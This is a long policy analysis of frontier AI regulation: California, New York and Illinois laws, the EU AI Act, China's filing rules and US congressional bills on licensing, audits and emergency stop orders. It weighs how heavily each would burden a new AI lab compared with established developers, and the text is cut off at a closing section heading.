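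One clause of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates a register of large frontier developers rather than a licence. From January 2027, no such developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and the people officials can contact, but nothing about the model's safety. The clause gives the state agency no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

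Having to disclose owners might bother investors more than the fee. A large, privately held developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or has held one in the past five years. Many venture funds would rather keep their stakes private, but the rule applies to very few venture-funded companies, because few both train frontier models and earn $500 million a year.

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state rules, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine see a de facto national standard, because the laws are similar and developers release the same model everywhere. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so few developers could afford to avoid those states.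 A company that meets the shortest deadline and passes the Illinois audit will satisfy most requirements of the other two laws.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a different criticism. It argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is largely right about the state laws. The Illinois audit has the same weakness as the Accord's, since the company writes the standards. The laws help outsiders notice a weak framework but give officials little power to demand a better one.

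### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has a wider reach, covering every general-purpose model on the European market, with exemptions for some open-source ones. Its main duties for such models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

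The developer also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute used to train it. The law sets no minimum revenue, so it applies to a start-up as much as to Google.

CSIS concludes that the EU's AI Act covers more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The Act extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of basic rights, for example, while the state laws are limited to mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The Act does not generally require outside evaluation of models, which was as controversial in Brussels as in Sacramento. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that similar information goes to the public in California but directly to regulators in the EU.

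The European Commission can also restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the market if the developer breaks the rules or the model poses a serious risk. None of the three states gave its officials this power. It is still not a licence, because a developer does not need permission before release, but an investor might worry more about withdrawal than about a fine. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission gained the power to impose them in August 2026.

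Smaller developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An American lab can also avoid the Act's duties by releasing its model only in the United States, but it then gives up a large market.

### The federal order against state laws

The Trump administration regarded the state laws as an obstacle. On 11 December 2025 the president signed a second major order on AI regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It argued, among other things, that state laws sometimes regulate conduct beyond the state's borders and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

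A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this order worked indirectly. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. According to the White House text, states with such laws could lose some federal funding unless they signed a binding agreement not to enforce them while receiving the money.

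The order still allowed for reporting duties. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a "Federal reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (White House, 2025). Developers might well prefer one national form to several state ones. California and Illinois already let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has recognised that rule.

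So far the order has not stopped states from passing AI laws. By 1 July 2026, more than half of them had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that session, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Illinois adopted the strictest of the frontier laws almost seven months after Trump signed the order. Connecticut dropped a broader bill that had failed twice and passed a law with rules for frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

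The order may have had more effect on other kinds of AI law. The law firm Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) reported in April that some states were reconsidering or delaying such laws. It is hard to know how much federal pressure contributed, because several of these laws, including Colorado's, had faced strong opposition within their states for years. Only an act of Congress could reliably override the state laws, and several federal bills have proposed doing so.

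### What each rule would ask of a new lab

A hypothetical new AI lab in San Francisco has raised $2 billion, has no revenue and plans one large training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It rents 60,000 H100 chips for a little over three months, which costs about $280 million. It intends to release the model throughout the United States and in Europe. The table shows its duties under each rule, including the two that no longer apply or never did.

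| Rule | From planning or training onwards | At release and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Report training plans, security and ownership of weights | Report results of safety tests |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plan and means of complete shutdown | Yearly audit; no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | Report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Short transparency report |
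| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Report incidents within 72 hours | Short transparency report |
| Illinois act (from 2027) | Report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers | Short transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission | Test and reduce risks; secure the model; document it; report incidents |

Under the 2023 order, the lab would have had to file reports before it started training, but the order would not have delayed the run. The lab would not have had to report the cluster, because 60,000 chips fall short of 10²⁰ operations a second and the cloud company owns them anyway.

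SB 1047 would have held the lab to the same rules as Google, because its cost threshold was based on what a developer spent, and the lab would have spent nearly three times the minimum. The lab would have needed a safety plan, a shutdown mechanism and an auditor before it had any customers. A first fine could have reached $28 million. With $2 billion in the bank, the lab could have afforded all this, but its investors would also have had to consider whether a court might later find the release unreasonable.

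The laws that California, New York and Illinois actually passed require very little of the lab. Because it has no revenue, it doesn't need a published framework, an ownership statement or an audit. The Californian and Illinois fines don't apply to it either. It mainly has to publish a page or two when it releases the model, report any disaster promptly and tell its safety staff about their rights. These duties seem very unlikely to keep a company with $2 billion out of the market.

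The EU would be the most demanding regulator this lab faces today. The training run uses twenty times the compute of the European threshold, so every duty for models with systemic risk would apply on the day of release. Because the lab has no revenue, the maximum fine would be €15 million, about 1 per cent of the money it has raised. The greater danger is that the Commission could order it to withdraw its only product.

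With a slightly smaller training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the lab would fall outside all three state laws, but the European duties would still apply. Such a model could still be at the frontier, given Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. Depending on how the states count later rounds of training, some of the world's most capable models may not be "frontier models" in the legal sense.

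California and Illinois also count the revenue of all companies under common control with the lab, so if Microsoft bought a controlling stake, the lab would immediately become a large developer. An ordinary minority investment by Microsoft or a venture fund would not have that effect.

If the lab stayed independent and earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028. It would then need a published framework, and its first Illinois audit would be due from the end of March. A first violation in either state could cost it up to $1 million, or about 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

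## How a licence would work, and whether it would favour large firms

The state laws and the EU's AI Act let a developer train and release a model without official permission. A licensing regime would make it illegal to do one or both without a licence. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for such a regime in 2023, and researchers have since described in some detail how one could work. Many venture investors think licensing would do more than any other measure to keep out new labs.

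### Why permission might have to come first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known early case for licensing. Several of the white paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though they did not write on their employers' behalf.

One of their worries was that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, and Meta could not get them back. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, but if a later model could help an amateur design a pathogen, a fine for releasing it would not remove the copies. The worry is smaller for a model that runs only on its developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off.

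Thieves can also steal a model before its release, so *Certified Safe* (2024), the most detailed licensing proposal, would begin controls before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers use new models internally and show them to paid testers long before the public sees them. A rule that took effect only at release would miss both the thefts and this early use.

The remaining argument is that penalties after a disaster come too late, and drug regulation provides an example. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common strep-throat medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

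Lawsuits are the usual alternative to permits, and *Certified Safe* gives two reasons they would deter AI developers less than they deter most companies. A victim normally has to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody has settled what careful development looks like. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns. A company worth $2 billion loses the same $2 billion whether it causes $5 billion of harm or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

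These arguments support different rules. The LLaMA leak supports a permit for releasing weights. The risk of theft supports strict security during training, but inspectors could enforce it without anyone approving the training run. The argument about late penalties is the broadest, and it depends most on how likely a disaster is.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that last condition. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive. Three years later Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argued that licensing was now justified. Sexton conceded that the catastrophes were still theoretical but said the capabilities that could cause them, especially for cyber attacks, already existed.

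### Permission to release and permission to train

Anderljung and colleagues describe separate licences for deployment and development. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to test its finished model, bring in outside experts and show that it had met safety standards. It would keep the licence only as long as it kept meeting them.

The test results would determine what the developer could do next. If the model showed no sign of severe risk, the developer could release it without extra restrictions. If the results were unclear, the developer could still release it but would have to monitor it closely for perhaps a year. For a model with both dangerous and safe uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities or limit how they could modify it. If no safeguard could reliably contain a severe risk, the developer should store the model securely without releasing it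 and consider deleting it.

A developer would need a development licence before starting a training run. To get one, it might have to show that it could protect the model's weights, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the risks of the planned run. Licensing development is less common than requiring approval before sale, but there are precedents. In the United States, anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, screen the people who have access and admit inspectors.

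Governments could license each model, or they could license the company, as they do with banks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason to regulate companies: developers now change their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins. For an established company, a single company licence would be cheaper than a licence for each model. A new lab would gain less, because it would have to pass the full company examination to release its only product.

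### A design borrowed from aircraft certification

Advocates of licensing often call for "an FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. *Certified Safe* takes some ideas from the FDA but mainly follows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that would supervise any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would go through five phases:

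1. While planning, it tells the agency how much training compute it expects to use. Below the threshold, it has no more to do.
2. Before training, it applies for authorisation. The application describes the model, the data, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. It also predicts how capable the model will be at various points during training.
3. During training, the agency compares the model's progress with those predictions. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a list of safety requirements and on the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
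4. After training, the developer runs the tests. Officials repeat a sample of them with full access to the model and decide whether to approve its release, and on what conditions.
5. After release, the developer keeps testing the model and reports any incidents, and the agency can suspend or revoke the approval.

The predictions in the second phase give developers a reason to estimate their models' abilities accurately. A developer that overestimates them has to pay for security it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks an interruption. The agency could pause a run if, say, the model already matched the world's best a third of the way through. The tests are planned during training, which takes months anyway, so this part of the paperwork need not add to the delay.

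The list of safety requirements is the weakest part of the plan, as *Certified Safe* admits. Aviation rules are exact. Each emergency light in an airliner, for example, must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Engineers wrote thousands of conditions like this for large aircraft over decades of flights and accidents. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. The standard tests of AI ability become too easy within a few years, and a regulator can't write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

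*Certified Safe* also makes the FAA look better than it was. It cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

### Government testers or private ones

Sexton compares two candidates for doing the testing. One is CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests models when developers agree to it. The other is an Independent Verification Organization, a new kind of private auditor that the government would license and developers would pay.

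If CAISI tested the models, it would be clear who was responsible, and its staff could use classified information about biological or cyber threats. Sexton's main concerns are speed and political interference. Developers release models every few months, while the FDA can take years to approve a product. In June 2026 it approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A White House that controlled the testers could also favour companies it liked and punish others.

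Private auditors might be quicker and harder for a president to pressure. But they would depend on the companies they examined for business. There are only about six frontier developers, so an auditor that offended one could lose about a sixth of its possible customers. Sexton notes the danger that auditors would become rubber stamps. In the main bill that the memo examines, the Commerce Secretary keeps the power to block a model, so private auditing would not keep politics out of the decision.

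Ball prefers private bodies too, but would make the system optional. The government would authorise several competing certifiers, and a developer that met one certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. A developer could still operate without certification, so this is not a licence. A small lab might find it hard to go without, though, because it would face lawsuits that its certified rivals did not.

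The tester's funding may matter more than who the tester is. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. At $300,000 per employee, $15 million pays for about 50 people, while the FAA's certification service has more than 1,400. If 50 people ran a mandatory test, there would probably be delays, which would most hurt companies with no other product to sell.

### The argument that licences protect large firms

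The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known case against licensing. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, reports his claim that big companies "want a government-protected cartel". Andreessen said that an AI company would need large numbers of lawyers and former officials to stay in business, which neither start-ups nor the volunteers who write open-source software could afford. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm he co-founded, declined to say which companies he meant.

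Andreessen had interests on both sides, as an investor in start-ups and a member of Meta's board. The argument deserves an answer whoever makes it, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Getting a licence has a fixed cost, which is much the same for a small developer as for a large one.
2. A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small developer.
3. Large developers will shape the rules to suit themselves.
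4. Therefore fewer new labs will enter the market.

The fixed cost of compliance looks small compared with the cost of training. If a licence cost $20 million, it would add about 7 per cent to the cost of the $280 million training run at the hypothetical San Francisco lab that has raised $2 billion, and few investors would abandon a project over that increase.

But training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, while the paperwork for a licence does not. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model as capable as those at the threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, will cost only $1 million by 2028. The projected fall may well be too steep. If it is even roughly right, a $20 million licence would then cost about twenty times as much as the training.

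Many of these cheap models would fall below a fixed threshold, however capable they were. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many small developers. *Certified Safe* lists this as one of the deep problems with its plan and suggests several thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower ones.

*Certified Safe* calls the risk of a heavier burden on small developers a shallow problem. It argues that few small firms would cross the threshold and that the regulator could subsidise those that did. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend subsidies for new entrants.

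Large developers could fund the subsidies. Industry fees supply $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA spends on the safety of medical products, and the agency can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. If six AI developers equally split the $100 million budget that Sexton wants for CAISI, each would pay about $17 million, which is trivial for Google but nearly 1 per cent of everything the San Francisco lab has raised. If the shares were based on revenue instead, the lab would pay nothing until it had revenue.

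Subsidies would not remove the advantage of experience, however. *Certified Safe* cites research on drug approval suggesting that companies with many products get faster decisions and have to supply less evidence. The paper's own proposal could easily have the same effect, because officials would decide how closely to supervise a project based partly on the developer's record with the process. That is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it means OpenAI's tenth model might pass more quickly than a new lab's first, even if the new lab's model were safer.

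**Would large developers write the rules?** Ball, who opposes central regulation, doubts that large developers would try very hard to do so. In recent decades, technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Ball worries more about others, such as lawyers, hospitals, universities and media companies, who all have reasons to fear AI and could direct their pressure at a single regulator. They might demand, for instance, that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice from a chatbot, which would hurt large and small developers alike.

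OpenAI's request for licensing in 2023 is an obvious exception to Ball's generalisation. It is weak evidence of a plot, since people who sincerely fear their own product would also ask for licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which employees of large developers helped to write, warns that regulation can strengthen incumbents. It recommends waiting periods before former officials can work for companies they regulated, and including a wide range of groups in rule-making.

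Ball describes how capture can grow without a plot, out of ordinary contact between regulators and companies, because officials defer to engineers who know more than they do. The 737 MAX is a good example. Capture will be hard to avoid in AI, where the developers employ most of the people who understand the largest models. If those people help set the tests, the tests will probably resemble what their employers already do. A lab with an unusual design would then have to show that the standard tests make sense for its model, or pay to develop new ones.

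Even if all this is true, a licence could keep out few additional labs, because the cost of chips and the shortage of experienced researchers already stop most newcomers. A licence might help a few of them. A hospital that would never risk buying from an unknown lab might do so if the government had approved the lab's model. *Certified Safe* mentions this benefit in passing, and it is probably more important for a newcomer than for Google.

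The evidence from other licensed industries is mixed. Two companies make nearly all the world's large airliners, which is a concern for a plan based on aircraft certification, although the cost of designing an airliner would keep most firms out anyway. Drug approval is slower and more expensive than anything *Certified Safe* proposes, yet investors have funded thousands of small biotechnology companies. Many of those companies sell their best drug, or the whole company, to a large manufacturer before the final trials. New AI labs might survive under a strict licence in the same way, by selling ideas to established labs.

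### How heavy the burden would be

A simple formula helps to compare developers:

burden = (fixed cost + months of delay × monthly spending) ÷ capital raised

Most published estimates of the fixed cost are for rules lighter than a licence. The Commerce Department's figures for its 2024 draft reporting rule come to about $100,000 a year per company. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a firm would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality controls the EU planned to require for high-risk AI systems. The FDA may be a better guide to the cost of a full licence. It charged about $4 million in 2024 to review a new drug with clinical data. Adding 50 specialists at $300,000 each would bring the total to about $19 million, though this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

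The table applies that figure to a small start-up, the San Francisco lab and Anthropic. The monthly spending of the two new firms is also illustrative. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion and spent about $3.3 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The longer delay is the FDA's median review time for new drugs in 2022, down from 32.5 months in 1980.

| Developer | Capital raised | Monthly spending affected | Fixed cost only | 3-month delay | 11-month delay |
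|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | $200 million | $5 million | 10% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| San Francisco lab | $2 billion | $50 million | 1% | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| Anthropic, all spending | $141 billion | $3.3 billion | 0.01% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Anthropic, a tenth of spending | $141 billion | $330 million | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

The $20 million fixed cost is about 70 times heavier for the San Francisco lab than for Anthropic, but it is still only 1 per cent of the lab's capital. The delay costs far more. Halving a three-month review would save the lab $75 million, nearly four times as much as a subsidy covering the whole fixed cost.

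If Anthropic wastes all of its spending during a delay, its burden is almost as heavy as the new lab's, because its spending has grown along with its capital. But while it waited for approval of one model, Anthropic would keep selling its older models, and its researchers would start on the next. The last row, in which it wastes a tenth of its spending, therefore seems closer to the truth. Some of the new lab's work would continue too, but even if it wasted only half of its spending during a three-month delay, its burden would be 4.75 per cent, more than six times Anthropic's.

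Licensing would burden the small start-up most, but the threshold would probably exempt it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million of the firm's $200 million, so it would need a licence only if it spent most of its money on one model or if the regulator lowered the threshold.

The formula leaves out how a delay affects the model's value. *Certified Safe* observes that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so a model that waited 11 months could be nearly obsolete on release. American law can extend a drug company's patent to make up for part of the time lost in review. An AI developer has no similar protection, and its competitors may release better models while it waits. A licence that takes a year to obtain is therefore a very different policy from one that takes two weeks, even if the wording of the law is the same.

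### New labs under China's filing rules

China offers a partial test of licensing. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but it works as a de facto licence because companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept it before they open the service to the public.

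The rules have no compute or revenue threshold, so a start-up needs acceptance just as the search company Baidu does. But they apply only to public services, so a company can train a model of any size, or use one internally, without filing.

The test is mostly about content. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, quotes the requirement to uphold "core socialist values" and the ban on content that harms the nation's image. Under official technical guidance from February 2024, companies should have people check the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials also run their own tests on the models. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the paper that the company's model had failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear,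 and that the process had taken months.

Zhang argues that licences are the wrong tool for risks of this kind and can harm competition. If one chatbot gives biased or false answers, people can compare it with other chatbots, newspapers and search engines, and a licence that leaves fewer competitors makes this harder. The argument works for misinformation but not for biological weapons, because a dangerous recipe from one chatbot is just as dangerous if the others refuse to give it.

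The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Three months later the total was 346. The list includes products from banks, phone makers and other established companies, and most of the services do not come from new labs.

The first companies accepted, at the end of August 2023, included Baidu and ByteDance, but also the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, which was less than five months old. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, entered the market after the rules had appeared, and DeepSeek later matched one of OpenAI's leading models. So a requirement to get approval before release, with no exemption for small firms, did not prevent new labs from starting or getting close to the frontier.

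Some of the newcomers might have found it harder outside China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the newcomers had a huge market without the strongest foreign competitors. We also can't tell from the record how many founders gave up because of the rules. And a thousand questions about politics and decency are much easier to prepare for than a certification process with thousands of requirements.

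The timing also helped, because a Chinese lab applies when it has a finished model, which it can show to investors while it waits. Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, Baichuan would have needed official approval before training a model above the threshold.

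## Bills in Congress to license, audit or block frontier models

Licensing became a serious proposal in Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Independent experts would audit the models.

Altman wanted to exempt small companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale from licensing, to avoid slowing them down. He suggested that Congress could either set a threshold of training compute, which would be easy to apply, or list the capabilities that would make a model subject to licensing, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. OpenAI would presumably have needed a licence either way. Another witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to build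 on existing regulators.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a short framework for legislation that September. It proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The framework also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, with no compute or revenue threshold. A start-up with a small facial-recognition model might therefore have needed a licence that Altman's proposal would not have required.

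Support for licensing then faded. CSIS contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later efforts to stop even the states from regulating frontier AI. Altman changed his position too, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. OpenAI had more competitors by then, so it would have had more reason to want licensing if its main aim had been to keep them out.

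### Compulsory tests that nobody can fail

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025, would require tests of frontier models instead of a licence. The Energy Department would test any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include the training data and model weights. Releasing a model without taking part would be illegal.

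Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* correctly described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models before selling them. Officials would report on the risks but could not forbid a release because of the results, and the developer could release the model as soon as it received the report. The bill therefore does not create a licence, but it could come to work like one because it sets no time limit for the tests and leaves unclear whether a developer must wait for them to finish. A slow department could delay a release for months by asking for more material.

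The bill has no exemption for small firms, and its fine starts at $1 million a day whatever the firm's size. Anthropic spends that amount on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. For the hypothetical San Francisco lab that has raised $2 billion, a year of fines at that rate would take 18 per cent of its capital.

The Energy Secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it, which would reassure investors. Another provision might alarm venture investors and give them reason to delay investing, because the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licences. It would also have to develop options for managing the arrival of superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, welcomed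 this, writing in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that it was a sign the senators took the subject seriously.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, shows no later action.

Senator Mark Warner's narrower Secure AI Act, from 2026, would give the National Security Agency 21 days' access to a model but would not require the developer to get the agency's approval. If the San Francisco lab, which spends $50 million a month, had to wait those 21 days before release, it would lose at most $35 million, or less than 2 per cent of its capital. A fixed period also helps a small company plan.

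### The FRONTIER Act and the draft behind it

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also have given CAISI, which exists only by decision of the Commerce Department, a basis in law.

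Most of the argument over the draft was about its effect on state laws. It would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois could be among them. In ArcaMax's version of the Roll Call report, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little in exchange. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal" in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but worse than nothing unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

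Obernolte and Trahan took out the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a short report with each release and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

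A developer enters the middle tier once it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must then publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.

Developers in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also hire a government-licensed auditor, called an Independent Verification Organization. An ordinary auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, while the licensed one judges whether the framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The licensed auditor reports to the Commerce Department at least every six months. Licensed auditing partly fixes the main weakness of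 the Illinois audit, which is that the company writes the standards.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such auditors, supported the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wanted a competitive market of auditors who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model could lose its licence, though people harmed by the model could sue the auditor only if they proved wilful misconduct.

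Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's tiers mostly achieve this, but in one respect the bill is harder on new labs than the June draft was. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, so the San Francisco lab would have had no duties under its frontier rules. The July bill would put the lab in the lowest tier, where it could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. California and Illinois fine only large developers.

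The lab would soon leave the lowest tier. At $50 million a month, it would spend $1 billion in 20 months, and it would then have to have a framework and an annual audit once its revenue reached $50 million. California's corresponding duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue.

A clause much like the one in Illinois would also require middle-tier developers to register and pay a fee, but neither clause requires a licence.

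More seriously, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The bill directs officials to consider better algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the threshold. Like the state laws, the bill might therefore miss some of the world's most capable models, and only Congress could correct that.

### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model without seeking permission, but the Commerce Secretary could stop the model afterwards or during training. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a disaster on the scale that California's law describes. The power would apply to all three tiers, so a small lab exempt from audits could still receive an order.

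The procedure in the House bill has two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning if there was no time to give it. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing before the Secretary or someone the Secretary appointed. Courts could not review the order at this stage unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional.

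A final order would need written reasons and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. The developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would ask whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, an easier test for the government to meet than proving that the model is dangerous. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Breaking it could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

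A provisional order followed by one final order could therefore halt a model for 135 days. If the San Francisco lab had to keep paying its researchers and renting its chips during that time, it would spend about $225 million, or 11 per cent of its capital. The order could cover new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the lab could not easily avoid it by training a replacement. Although the lab would probably never receive such an order, an investor would have to consider that one official could suspend the lab's only product for more than six weeks before a court could normally intervene.

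The bill also protects developers from the government. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some of the informal control that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. An official might still avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as protecting exports.

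Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The two bills might conflict if Congress passed both as written, because the FRONTIER Act gives its exclusive procedure to the Commerce Secretary.

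Anthropic preferred to have a judge decide whether to block a model. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order blocking a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. American antitrust officials also have to go to court to stop a merger, but a merger rarely endangers lives while the case is pending.

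Anthropic's draft is the safest of these proposals for a new lab, because the lab could keep selling its model until the government persuaded a judge to block it. For the same reason, it offers the weakest protection against a dangerous release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but did not mention the harm from leaving it available.

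In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill and might introduce it within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. The draft would also impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. This duty could worry a small developer more than an audit would, because the developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until somebody sues.

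### Approval before release returns

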